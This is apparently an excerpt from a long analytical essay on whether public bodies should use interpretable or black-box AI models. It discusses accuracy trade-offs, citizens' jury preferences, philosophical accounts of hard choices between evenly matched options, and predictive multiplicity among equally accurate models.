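Two datasets cannot support a general rule. INSEAD Knowledge's 2023 article *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a comparison of interpretable and black-box models on nearly 100 datasets. The researchers assumed that people can keep track of only about seven rules, so the interpretable models had to be very small. According to the article, such a model could replace a black box without losing accuracy in almost 70 per cent of the datasets.

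In the study behind the article, however, the best black box beat the best interpretable model in about 69 per cent of the 90 datasets. The advantage was usually small, so the article may be counting small losses as none, but in a few datasets it was very large. These results support Rudin's practical advice better than the claim that there is no trade-off. She advises organisations to try an interpretable model first and use a black box only if it is clearly better. COMPAS, for example, a black box that American courts use to predict future arrests, was no more accurate than a model that considered only age and criminal history, according to INSEAD Knowledge. But for images, sound and video, a black box may be the only feasible option.

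*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Some are much more flexible than a points score. An explainable boosting machine, for instance, learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a person can see how the prediction changes with income or age. This method was among the best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, the kind a benefits office usually needs, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably indicate which would do well. An office would therefore have to try several, and some of the methods that produce the most compact models take much longer to train.

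Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models only with one another, so their results do not show how much accuracy a black box would add. They cite a recent comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although that comparison covered a narrower range of interpretable models.

Less evidence comes from working public services. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who draw on more than 100 projects with governments and non-profit organisations, note that such projects often combine very different records, for example from jails, ambulances and mental health clinics. Reducing these records to a few meaningful inputs takes a lot of work and may not always succeed. In 2023 they called for tests of interpretable models against opaque ones on several real policy problems. Billa and colleagues' study is not such a test, because it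 uses a general collection of benchmark data and includes no opaque models. For now, a public body has to compare the models itself, using its own data and the measure that matters for its decision.

### What two citizens' juries preferred

If an office has made the comparison and the black box is clearly more accurate, whether to use it depends partly on what the people affected would want. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. A citizens' jury is a group chosen to resemble the wider population that hears from experts and discusses a question before voting. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days.

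The jurors considered four kinds of decision, and for each they chose one of three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation. System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, which showed what factors were important but not how they affected the result. System C was more accurate than the expert and gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

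| Decision | System A (full explanation) | System B (partial explanation) | System C (most accurate, no explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Kidney transplants | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about the consequences of a mistake. A wrong diagnosis could kill a patient, and a kidney that one patient's body rejected might have saved another. Jurors also thought that people who have had a stroke seldom ask how the doctor identified it. Some compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". But the comparison leaves out the patients who did not get the kidney, who have more reason to ask how the recipient was chosen.

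For recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they did not think a job necessarily had one best candidate. They thought an explanation could help rejected applicants do better next time. Criminal justice was the most heated topic. Jurors doubted that software could handle such a complicated judgement alone, and worried about the lasting effects of a wrong decision. They thought an explanation would help people discover bias, challenge unfair decisions and talk to offenders about what came next. Some replied that people are biased too, and that AI might correct this.

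Jurors could vote for System C and still value explanations. In the kidney case, nearly all of them chose System C, which gave no explanations, yet 36 per cent considered it at least fairly important for a patient to receive one.

The main limit of the study is that the organisers set the trade-off themselves. They chose accuracy levels that would present a clear choice, rather than levels real systems had reached, and jurors could not vote for a system that was both highly accurate and well explained. The votes therefore show what jurors would give up if they had to choose, but not whether real systems would require that choice. The witnesses may also have affected the votes. On the medical decisions, jurors heard from people close to those affected, including a patient waiting for a kidney. On the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from anyone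 in April's position.

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law giving everyone an explanation in all circumstances might go against what people want. This conclusion is fair when providing an explanation reduces accuracy. But as they acknowledge, simple models in healthcare are sometimes just as accurate as complex ones, and then a patient would gain nothing by giving up the explanation.

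A larger and more recent experiment found a similar but weaker pattern. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose a system for an organisation to use. The options were 75 per cent accurate and fully transparent, 85 per cent accurate and partly transparent, or 95 per cent accurate and not transparent. The odds of preferring accuracy were about 1.9 times as high for diagnosing an eye disease as for hiring or credit scoring, and 1.7 times as high as for criminal justice. But the factors the researchers varied explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in people's choices. People who were more inclined to trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy, and those who liked to explore technology in depth tended to choose transparency. An organisation therefore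 cannot infer what most people want just from the kind of decision it makes.

### How many errors people would have to correct

The jurors mostly treated accuracy and explanations as separate benefits. But if explanations help people get wrong decisions overturned, a less accurate but explainable model may lead to fewer wrong decisions in the end.

Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases. An opaque model that is 90 per cent accurate makes 1,000 errors, and an explainable model that is 88 per cent accurate makes 1,200. Assume that people can correct only explained errors and that nobody reverses a correct decision. The explainable model then leaves fewer errors if people correct more than 200 of its 1,200, or about 17 per cent. In general, if the opaque model makes *O* errors and the explainable model makes *E*, people must correct a share of more than *(E − O) / E* of the explainable model's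 errors for it to leave fewer.

The share of errors that people would have to correct depends heavily on the difference in accuracy. With the 89 and 88 per cent that Bell and colleagues found, people would have to correct just over 100 of 1,200 errors, or about 8 per cent. With the 95 and 75 per cent in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, they would have to correct more than 2,000 of 2,500, or 80 per cent.

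The result also depends on the other assumptions. People can sometimes correct errors without an explanation, for instance by asking an official to decide the case afresh. If they correct 10 per cent of the opaque model's errors, 900 remain, and the explainable model leaves fewer errors only if people correct more than 300 of its errors, or 25 per cent. Reviewers can also reverse correct decisions. If they reverse 1 per cent of the 8,800 cases the explainable model gets right, they add 88 errors. If none of the opaque model's errors are corrected, people would then have to correct more than 288 of the explainable model's errors, or 24 per cent, for it to leave fewer.

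Few people complain about a benefit they should not have received. If half of the 1,200 errors are wrongful refusals and only these are contested, people have to correct more than 200 of the 600, or more than a third. If only half of those wrongly refused appeal, more than two thirds of their appeals must succeed. If the office considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful payment, and half of the opaque model's errors are also refusals, correcting more than 150 of the 600 would be enough.

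Discovering an error also helps only if it is still worth correcting. Doctors have to treat a stroke before anyone can contest the diagnosis, so most of the 200 additional errors would harm patients. This is a better argument for the jurors' choice than the observation that patients seldom ask questions. A benefits office, by contrast, can reopen a claim and pay the arrears, although the claimant may have fallen behind on her rent by then.

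Nobody has a reliable figure for how many errors explanations help people correct, and the experiments give little reason to assume it is high. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023), 559 participants estimated how likely defendants were to commit another crime before trial. Some saw only the defendant's details, others also saw a model's risk score, and others saw the score with an explanation. Different explanations helped with different aspects of the task, but they did not improve the combined accuracy, fairness and reliability of people's predictions.

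Amarasinghe and colleagues likewise found no conclusive evidence that explanations help professionals decide when to overrule a model. In one study they discuss, anaesthetists anticipated dangerously low oxygen levels better with a model's predictions and explanations than with the patient's data alone. But the researchers did not test the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may explain the improvement.

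The participants in these experiments checked a model's advice about somebody else. Marta knows the facts of her own case and can spot a mistake such as the one about the returned deposit, but the participants who assessed defendants had no such knowledge. So correcting 17 per cent of the errors may be realistic when most of them come from wrong facts in the file, and much harder when the facts are right and the prediction is wrong.

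### Accurate at what?

A real trade-off between two properties of a model does not by itself mean that the values behind them conflict, and Fazelpour argues that many philosophers and policymakers overlook this. Accuracy is valuable because it should lead to better decisions, and interpretability because it should help people to understand, trust or contest those decisions, but neither benefit is certain. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions when they learned that a simple decision tree had produced them.

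A less accurate model can lead to more accurate decisions when a person works with it. Fazelpour imagines a person who works with one of two models on two equally common kinds of case. Model 1 has an average error of 0.50 on each kind. Model 2 is less accurate overall, with an error of 0.45 on the first kind and 0.65 on the second. The person has an error of 0.75 on the first kind and 0.45 on the second. If whoever is better at each kind of case decides it, the average error is 0.475 with Model 1 and 0.45 with Model 2, because Model 2 does better on the cases the person finds hard. This works only if somebody knows which cases to leave to the model, and an interpretable model may make that easier to see.

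Models also change, and an update that makes a model more accurate overall can introduce errors in cases where users had learned to rely on it. Fazelpour therefore thinks that giving up some accuracy can improve decisions in the long run, and that debates about which value should come first often miss such possibilities.

A model may also accurately predict the wrong thing. Fazelpour gives the example of a healthcare system that was meant to identify the patients with the greatest needs. Its designers used healthcare spending as a measure of need, but spending was an especially poor measure for Black patients. A model could have predicted spending perfectly and still overlooked people who were seriously ill.

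The school in Bell and colleagues' example faces a similar problem. It wants to find students who would benefit from tutoring, but the model predicts who will fail. As Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, a student may be struggling because of bullying, poor health or trouble getting to school. Tutoring may do little for such a student, even if the prediction is accurate.

The school and the healthcare system might solve this by predicting something closer to what they care about. For kidney transplants, a better prediction would not settle the hardest question, which is who should get the kidney. Suppose a model could predict exactly how long each transplant would last. One patient's new kidney would last fifteen years and another's twelve, but the second patient has waited longer and will die sooner without a transplant. If the hospital ranks patients by how long the transplant will last,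 somebody has already decided that the three extra years matter more than the longer wait and the greater urgency.

The jurors who voted for the most accurate system disagreed about its fairness. One called it the fairest because it considered only how suitable the organ was, while another feared that its data would favour patients who were already healthier. A simple, fully interpretable model could make the choice of target easier to notice, but it would not justify that choice. The second patient could learn from it that she had lost the kidney because of three years, but not why three years should count for more than her need. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about that.

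## Incomplete, disputed and evenly matched reasons

A dispute about how much three extra years should count is only one way in which the reasons for a decision can fail to settle it. The hospital may not know a relevant fact, or its software may lack a consideration that matters. Even if a doctor knows everything about both patients and nobody disagrees, the reasons may favour neither. These situations may look the same to a patient waiting for an answer, but they have different remedies, and more data helps with only some of them.

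### Missing facts and missing considerations

An unknown fact is the simplest problem. If the benefits office does not know whether a payment to Marta was a returned deposit, it can ask her landlord, and its rules will then settle the decision. More data can also help when the unknown fact is about the future and certainty is impossible. Nobody knows how long a transplanted kidney will last, but records of earlier transplants can improve the estimate.

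A system's data can also be accurate but incomplete. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, gives the example of Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. The algorithm considers five measurable features, which might include her age, her education and how long she stayed in earlier jobs. An explanation of the rejection describes how these features correlate with the result. If an institution has strong reasons to believe that Nora has another relevant feature, dignity, and that dignity has no common measure with the other five, it will disagree with the explanation even if everything in it is true.

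An explanation tool such as SHAP would not reveal the omission, because dignity is not among the model's inputs. More applications described by the same five features would not reveal it either. Somebody has to ask why the system considers only these features, and Kasirzadeh thinks a full explanation of Nora's rejection should include the choice of features.

Dignity is a slightly awkward example, because many people would say that everyone has it equally. It would then be a reason to treat Nora with more care, but not to prefer her to another candidate. Kasirzadeh describes a real case that is clearer. In 2019 a 96-year-old man appeared in court in Rhode Island for speeding in a school zone. He explained that he had been driving his disabled 63-year-old son, who had cancer, to the doctor. The judge called him "a good man" and dismissed the ticket. Kasirzadeh doubts that a neural network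 could represent such a judgement in numbers. This doubt is plausible for a network that receives a fixed list of measurements. A current language model could read the man's account, but only if somebody had given him a chance to submit one.

The remedy is therefore to add the missing consideration, either as an input or by letting a person take it into account. Somebody must then decide how much it should count.

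### Reasonable disagreement

People who agree about the facts may answer that question differently, and may even disagree about what kind of consideration is relevant. Kasirzadeh imagines someone who judges actions strictly by moral duties and receives an explanation based on which action has the best consequences. That person has reason to reject the explanation, even if it describes the calculation accurately, because they reject the moral theory behind it.

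More data can sometimes settle such a disagreement. Two doctors may give urgency different weights because one underestimates how long patients can safely wait, and survival figures could correct the mistake. If they still disagree, further figures will not help. The hospital could survey how many people share each doctor's view, but the results would not show which view is right. The doctors can try to persuade each other, and if they fail, somebody with the authority can set a rule for the hospital to follow, though this would not prove either doctor wrong.

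Doctors may disagree because one of them has reasoned badly, so disagreement does not show that there is no right answer. They may also agree when there is no right answer, and a doctor deciding alone may correctly conclude that the reasons favour neither patient.

Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination, which occurs when the reasons make neither option better and do not make the two equally good. One of his examples is a patient who must choose between an operation that will prolong her life but leave her in severe pain, and a shorter life without pain. Another common example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose during the Second World War between joining the Free French forces in England and staying with his mother. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, argue that studying the options or asking experts would not help determine whether patriotic duties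 are more important than duties to a parent.

### Two patients and a range of weights

For example, suppose a hospital can treat only one of two patients. It scores each out of 10 for urgency and for expected benefit, and everybody accepts the scores. Patient A scores 9 for urgency and 5 for benefit. Patient B scores 5 for urgency and 8 for benefit.

To combine the scores, the hospital needs a weight *w* for urgency, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − *w* for benefit. The totals are:

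A: 9*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 4*w*

B: 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*

They are equal when *w* = 3/7, or about 0.43. B ranks first if urgency has less weight than that, and A if it has more. Suppose that every weight from 0.35 to 0.55 is defensible, meaning that a well-informed person who reasons carefully could adopt it. The order changes within this range, so neither patient ranks first on every defensible weight.

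More data might still settle the order by changing the scores. If new tests raised A's expected benefit from 5 to 7, the order would change at a weight of 0.2, which is outside the range, and A would rank first at every defensible weight. A good argument could also settle the order by narrowing the range. If it ruled out weights below 0.45, A would rank first with her original scores. But if the scores are right and no argument can narrow the range, collecting more patient records will not settle the order.

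### Why this is not a tie

A and B may not be equally good candidates for treatment. If they were, even a slight improvement to one should make it better than the other. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls this test the Small Improvement Argument.

Suppose B's expected benefit rises from 8 to 8.2. The improved B is better than the original B on every weight in the range. If A and the original B were equal, the improved B would therefore also be better than A. But the improved total is 8.2 − 3.2*w*, which equals A's total at a weight of about 0.44. The order still changes inside the range:

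| Weight on urgency | A | B | B with a benefit of 8.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 6.40 | 6.95 | 7.08 |
| 3/7 (about 0.43) | 6.71 | 6.71 | 6.83 |
| 0.50 | 7.00 | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| 0.55 | 7.20 | 6.35 | 6.44 |

If 3/7 were the only defensible weight, however, A and B would be tied with the same total, and the improvement would put B ahead.

B's improvement can be larger than 0.2, if one objects that no doctor can measure so small a difference. She would rank first on every defensible weight only if her expected benefit rose above about 9.9. Chang deals with a similar problem in her example of choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet. If one dollop of whipped cream does not noticeably improve the pie, she adds a second and some cinnamon.

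The improvement must also concern something that matters to the decision. If B offered the hospital money, the hospital would benefit, but her claim to treatment would be no stronger.

The philosopher Joseph Raz applied the same test to a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and slightly improving the legal career would not make it better than the musical one. Raz calls such options "incommensurable", but Chang uses the word only for things that have no common unit of measurement. Her use is closer to the word's origin in Greek geometry, where mathematicians found that the side and diagonal of a square have no common unit, although the diagonal is obviously longer. Values can also be compared without a common unit, so the lack of one does not by itself leave a decision open. Kozlovski points out that justice has no unit, but that a policy of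 rejecting immigrants because of their names is clearly less just than a system of fair quotas.

### An answer that nobody knows

Perhaps there is a single correct weight, such as 0.41, that nobody knows. One patient would then have the stronger claim, or their claims would be exactly equal, and the range would show only how uncertain people are. Philosophers call this view epistemicism. Forrester defends it in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, partly because it is simpler than accounts that add something to the structure of value, such as gaps, and then have to explain it. Forrester also argues that only ignorance can adequately explain some facts about how far these puzzling cases extend.

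The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports a different argument, based on language. Of any two people, one is always at least as tall as the other, and some philosophers think all comparative words work this way as a matter of logic. If they are right, one patient's claim must always be at least as good as the other's.

Even if a correct weight exists, it differs from an ordinary missing fact. Medical tests can show how ill A is, but not how much urgency should count. Only moral reasoning could show that, if anything could.

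Chang has two objections to the view that ignorance is what makes choices hard. The first is that people sometimes have authority over the answer. If all that matters is which dessert tastes better to someone now, her own judgement settles it. She can still find that neither tastes better, and that adding a little cream to one of them does not change this. Chang thinks the same can happen when someone compares a week of severe pain with a year of moderate headaches. The second objection is that good decisions require practical certainty rather than knowledge. A person on her way to work can be sure enough that she switched off the kitchen lights, even if she does not strictly know it. Similarly, she can be sure enough that neither of two options is better and that they are not equal.

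These objections are less convincing in the case of the two patients. A hospital lacks the special authority over the strength of A's claim that a diner has over her own taste. Chang also accepts that practical certainty is harder to achieve when more is at stake. The small-improvement test cannot rule out ignorance either. Someone unsure whether the correct weight was 0.41 or 0.50 would not know whether to prefer A to B, and would be just as unsure if B's benefit were raised to 8.2.

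### Incomplete values

Raz thinks the problem lies in the values and not in what people know about them. As Kozlovski explains, Raz attributes such cases to an incomplete definition of how different criteria contribute to a value. Urgency and benefit both strengthen a patient's claim, for example, but nothing determines how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, writes that for Raz it is false that A is better than B, false that A is worse, and false that they are equally good.

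This account fits how people ordinarily think about their choices. Raz believes that people usually have several options that are reasonable to choose and not unreasonable to reject. Someone who becomes a lawyer instead of a clarinettist need not have made a mistake or thought the two careers exactly equal in value.

Raz also argues that some goods depend on people's refusal to compare them with other goods. Most people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that people who are capable of this kind of companionship do not think it can be compared with money. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which social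 conventions a person takes part in. In any case, a hospital could hardly refuse to compare its patients, since it has to decide whom to treat.

A more general worry is that choosing between options that nobody can compare may not be rational. Chang assumes that people can make hard choices rationally, and argues from this that the options must be comparable. Raz can reply that the reasons for treating A are enough to justify treating her, and that the reasons for treating B would also justify treating B. If Raz is right, the hospital can justify its choice without comparing the two options.

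### Vagueness

A third account treats "better" as a vague word, like "bald". Some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not, but for some it is neither true nor false that they are bald. Counting their hairs would not help, because the word has no exact boundary. Broome (1997) argues in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* that it can likewise be neither true nor false that one option is better than another.

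He keeps one option fixed and imagines gradual changes to the other. Piggins and Salles (2007) apply this to two job candidates by holding the quality of one candidate's research fixed and varying that of his teaching. For the two patients, we can leave A as she is and gradually raise B's expected benefit. A is better on every defensible weight if that benefit is below about 7.2, and B is if it is above about 9.9. Between those values, Raz would say it is false that B is better, while Broome would say it is neither true nor false.

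The range of weights fits Broome's account well. He discusses a similar model by the economist Amartya Sen, in which each person's good has a range of possible weights. Broome treats each set of weights as one way of making "better" precise. He applies a theory of vagueness on which a statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise, and false if it is false under all of them. "A is better than B" is true at a weight of 0.50 but not at 0.40, so on this theory it is neither true nor false.

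Oddly, on this account it is true that either one patient is better or they are equally good, because that holds at every weight, but none of the three possibilities is true by itself. It is not even false that the patients are equally good, because they are equal at a weight of 3/7. The small-improvement test, on this account, shows only that they are not definitely equal.

Broome's main argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, but not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better. He supports it with an example about Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians. Suppose the candidates are Exe and Wye, and it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye. Canberra should obviously name the next suburb after Exe, and Broome thinks this could not be obvious unless Exe was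 greater.

The collapsing principle is a problem for Raz. If there are cases in which it is false that either patient is better, one would expect the range of such cases to have a blurred boundary. As B's expected benefit rises, there should be a point at which it is still false that A is better but no longer quite false that B is. But the principle implies that B is better at that point, so the boundary must be perfectly sharp, although nobody can detect it. Broome finds this implausible and concludes that there are no such cases.

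He has since accepted that the principle has exceptions. In his chapter of the book edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he discusses one by Luke Elson, who prefers to spend his holidays in large countries but does not care how large they are. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. It is false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not false that France is better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. But Elson likes the two equally if France does not count as large, so France is definitely better only if it is definitely large, which it is not.

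Broome now relies more on the fact that such comparisons change by degrees. If B's benefit rises to 8.2, B outranks A at every weight at which it did before, and at a few more. The claim that B is better than A therefore seems closer to the truth for the improved B than for the original. This is easy to explain if "better" is vague, but harder if the claim is completely false in both cases. Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive.

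Vagueness may not need such a technical defence. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, without relying on the collapsing principle, that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases. Almost everyone already accepts that words like "better" are somewhat vague, so this explanation adds nothing new to the theory of value. But someone can accept that "better" is vague without accepting that vagueness explains every case. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on Broome's argument and presents a formal model that allows for both vagueness and genuine incommensurability in Raz's sense.

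### Parity

Chang thinks hard choices are hard because the options are on a par. They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She therefore treats parity as a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chang's argument that such options are comparable, which uses Mozart and Michelangelo as its example. In a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so Mozart is comparable to him. Chang thinks that a small change in a single respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable to every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. The argument also applies to the patients. A's claim is clearly stronger than B's would be with an expected benefit of 6, so raising that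 benefit to 8 in tiny steps should not make the two claims incomparable.

This is a reasonable argument against Raz, but parity faces a similar difficulty. As B's expected benefit gradually rises, some tiny increase must change the relation from "A is better" to "A and B are on a par". It is not obvious why a small change can do this if it cannot make two things incomparable.

Chang also argues that vagueness would make hard choices too easy. She thinks that if it is indeterminate what someone should do, it is always rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, which does not fit the difficulty of choosing a career or a place to live. Chang may underestimate how much can depend on a vague word. Whether A or B gets the treatment can depend on how "stronger claim" is made precise, and a doctor could find that choice very hard even if she agreed with Broome that the term is vague.

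We cannot tell from the numbers whether Broome or Chang is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Wlodek Rabinowicz on which two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either. If each defensible weight represents one permissible preference, the calculations would be the same, but it would be false, not merely indeterminate, that either patient is better.

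Even on this reading, Chang would probably not accept the range of weights as a complete account. Each weight sets an exact rate of exchange. At 0.35, a point of urgency is worth about half a point of benefit, and at 0.55 it is worth about 1.2 points. If urgency and benefit have no common unit, none of these rates is correct. Chang thinks widespread incommensurability makes standard models of rational choice, including some that health services use to ration care, "at best, inaccurate". The two-patient example can therefore show how the order depends on the weights, but not that values consist of weights.

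If the hospital treats A, B's grounds for complaint depend on which of these accounts is correct. If there is a correct weight that nobody knows, the hospital may have treated the wrong patient, although nobody could prove it. If the two patients are on a par, or if Raz is right, the hospital had enough reason to treat either of them and did not choose the wrong one. If "better" is vague, it may be neither true nor false that the hospital was justified in choosing A over B.

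## What an explanation leaves unanswered when several choices are defensible

Suppose the hospital's software recommends treating A, the doctor agrees, and B asks why. The software has given the doctor a faithful explanation, so she can answer B truthfully. Kozlovski argues that this answer may still not be enough if the reasons favoured neither patient. What it lacks depends on the kind of responsibility B has in mind.

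Kozlovski is most hopeful about accountability. Blame depends mostly on whether the doctor can rule out a clearly bad reason, and an explanation can reveal one even when the good reasons are evenly matched. If it showed that the software had marked B down for her race, the doctor could see that something was wrong without knowing how to weigh urgency against benefit. He has a reservation about systems that use hundreds or thousands of variables, because each variable may contribute so little that singling out one or two as the reasons is misleading.

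### The banana and the pear

Answerability is more difficult. Kozlovski imagines a meal-planning system that recommends a banana for dessert instead of a pear, and gives creaminess as its reason. The user supposes that creaminess must matter more than the pear's sweetness, or that soft fruits are better than crunchy ones. The system denies both. It agrees there were good reasons to choose the pear but repeats that it chose the banana because bananas are creamy, and the user no longer understands what is going on.

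Creaminess does count in favour of a banana, and it may be what produced the system's recommendation. It shows that a banana is an acceptable dessert, but not why the system recommended it over the pear, which is what the user wanted to know. Kozlovski assumes that whether a choice is rational depends on how strong the reasons for it are compared with the reasons for the alternatives.

In his other example, a system recommends giving an organ to one patient when it could just as reasonably have recommended another. The doctor who has to answer for the recommendation needs to know why the system selected the first patient. That patient's age, number of children or general health would not explain the choice, because other factors favour the second patient. Kozlovski concludes that the doctor would need detailed information about the trade-offs that the designers built into the system.

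### Two correct explanations of one ranking

The hospital can easily provide this information for A and B, because its software only adds up weighted scores. A scores four points more than B for urgency and three points less for expected benefit. How much each difference counts depends on the weight given to urgency:

| Weight on urgency | What urgency adds to A's lead | What benefit takes away | Result |
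|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | A wins by 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | B wins by 0.2 |

Each row is a faithful and complete account of a model with that weight. It includes the comparison that was missing from the talk about the banana. It also meets Baum and colleagues' main requirement for a reason explanation by showing what counted for and against each patient and how strongly. Both weights are defensible, but the two rows support opposite decisions and neither gives a reason for its weight. If the doctor reads out the first row, B can point out that she would have received the treatment if urgency had counted for 0.4, and ask why it counted for 0.5.

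No analysis of the software will give B an answer, but the minutes of a committee may, if a committee chose the weight. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* mentions a recently approved American policy that ranks patients for organs by weighted factors. Under a policy like that, B could at least find out who set the weights and how they defended them. If the software had learned its weight from past decisions, 0.5 would only summarise how doctors used to choose, which is no evidence that they chose well.

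Adding up weighted scores is itself a choice, and explaining one patient's rank does not justify it. The hospital could have treated the most urgent patient first and used expected benefit only to break ties, in which case A would have ranked first regardless of B's expected benefit. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, treat such choices as part of policy design and compare services that help the highest-ranked group until the money runs out with services that reserve a share for every group.

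The table also gives a reason to be less hopeful about accountability than Kozlovski is. At a weight of 0.4, B wins by only 0.2. If the software deducted 0.3 from B's total because of her race, A would win. But 0.3 is small compared with 1.6 and 1.8, so an explanation that mentioned only the main considerations would leave it out. When the legitimate reasons are nearly balanced, a small improper one can change the decision, and the doctor will discover it only if the explanation includes small contributions.

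### Whose judgement decided it?

At a weight of 0.5, a point of urgency counts as much as a point of benefit. This is a value judgement, and it determined B's outcome. Applying Zeiser's idea of an attributability gap, Kozlovski argues that if the doctor endorses the recommendation without knowing about this judgement, the decision does not express her values. He therefore wants explanations to cover both the value judgements a system generates and those its designers embedded in it.

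Even a doctor who sees that it would be reasonable to treat either patient has no obvious ground for objecting when an AI system recommends one of them. Kozlovski fears that she will stop contesting such recommendations and gradually lose ownership of her decisions.

She could close the gap by considering the weight and agreeing with it, but it is easy to agree with a number already on the screen. One test is whether she would have objected to 0.4. If she would have accepted it just as readily, her agreement may be sincere, but whoever set the weight decided between A and B.

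An earlier article, *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023), makes the stronger claim that people who leave hard choices to AI give up some of their power to shape who they are. Kozlovski compares people making ordinary decisions to detectives looking for the best answer, and people making hard choices to authors writing their own lives. This is convincing for someone choosing between music and accountancy, but less so for a hospital. B has no interest in her doctor's self-expression, and might prefer a rule that stays the same whoever is on duty. Kozlovski also asks whether a society should give priority to the worst off or to those who would benefit most, which suggests a better account of the hospital's case. The weight could express the values of the hospital or the public, and the doctor could apply it without making it her own. But it would express nobody's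 values if 0.5 was merely the software's default setting and nobody had decided on it.

### False precision

Kozlovski also objects to the numbers themselves. If two considerations have no common unit, designers who want to add them up have to invent one. He gives the example of an officer responding to a mutiny by soldiers with grievances such as unpaid wages or poor conditions. Some historical commanders negotiated, and others executed the mutineers. One could assign a precise weight to every aspect of the case and calculate the ideal response, but he thinks this is evidently absurd. An explanation that A "wins by 0.5" has a similar fault. B may take it to mean that the hospital measured her claim and found it half a point weaker.

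A more sophisticated formula might not settle the choice. *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* gives the hypothetical example of dividing a billion dollars among health institutions by the most refined standard anyone could devise for combining total health with need. Even that standard might leave two very different allocations, neither worse than the other.

The charge of false precision is fair when a hospital presents its weight as a measurement, but much weaker when the hospital presents it as a rule. Many countries set the voting age at exactly 18 so that officials treat everyone alike, not because people become mature at that age. A hospital could defend an exact weight in the same way. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* also points out that programming a decision is an opportunity to state values that doctors might otherwise leave unspoken. B can challenge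 a published weight more easily than a doctor's private sense of who needs help more.

To avoid misleading her, the hospital could also tell her the weight at which the order changes. She would then know how much depended on the choice of weight, but not whether that choice was right.

### Two models with the same accuracy

A model that learns from data raises the same problem less visibly. Suppose a bank has two models for predicting which of 1,000 applicants will repay a loan. Each is wrong about 100 applicants, and 60 of these are the same people. The models therefore disagree about 80 applicants: 40 whom only the first gets wrong and 40 whom only the second gets wrong. The results for these 80 depend on which model the bank adopted. Both models are 90 per cent accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

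Each of the 80 applicants either will or will not repay, so one of the models is right about each, but the bank lacks the evidence to tell which. The hospital choosing between A and B, by contrast, might have all the evidence there is and still not know whom to treat. A refused applicant is nevertheless left with a similar question. She could learn from faithful explanations why the first model refused her and why the second would have approved her, but not why the bank uses the first. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that Black and colleagues call this a "crisis of justifiability".

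The two models would have disagreed about 200 people if they had shared no errors, and about nobody if they had shared all of them. The number of people they disagree about therefore has to be measured.

### How often good models disagree

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) introduced two early measures in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. They compare the most accurate model of a given type with every other model of that type whose error rate is at most, say, one percentage point higher. *Ambiguity* is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one of these other models. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose predictions would change if the organisation switched to a single one of them. They prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the permitted difference in error rate, so the figure in the bank's case could not exceed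 200 in 1,000.

They applied these measures to simple scoring models on eight American datasets, most of them about whether people would be arrested again. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. On one dataset about COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy was 17 per cent. On a dataset about violent crime, the choice of model affected the predictions for 72.9 per cent of African Americans, compared with 37.2 per cent of white people.

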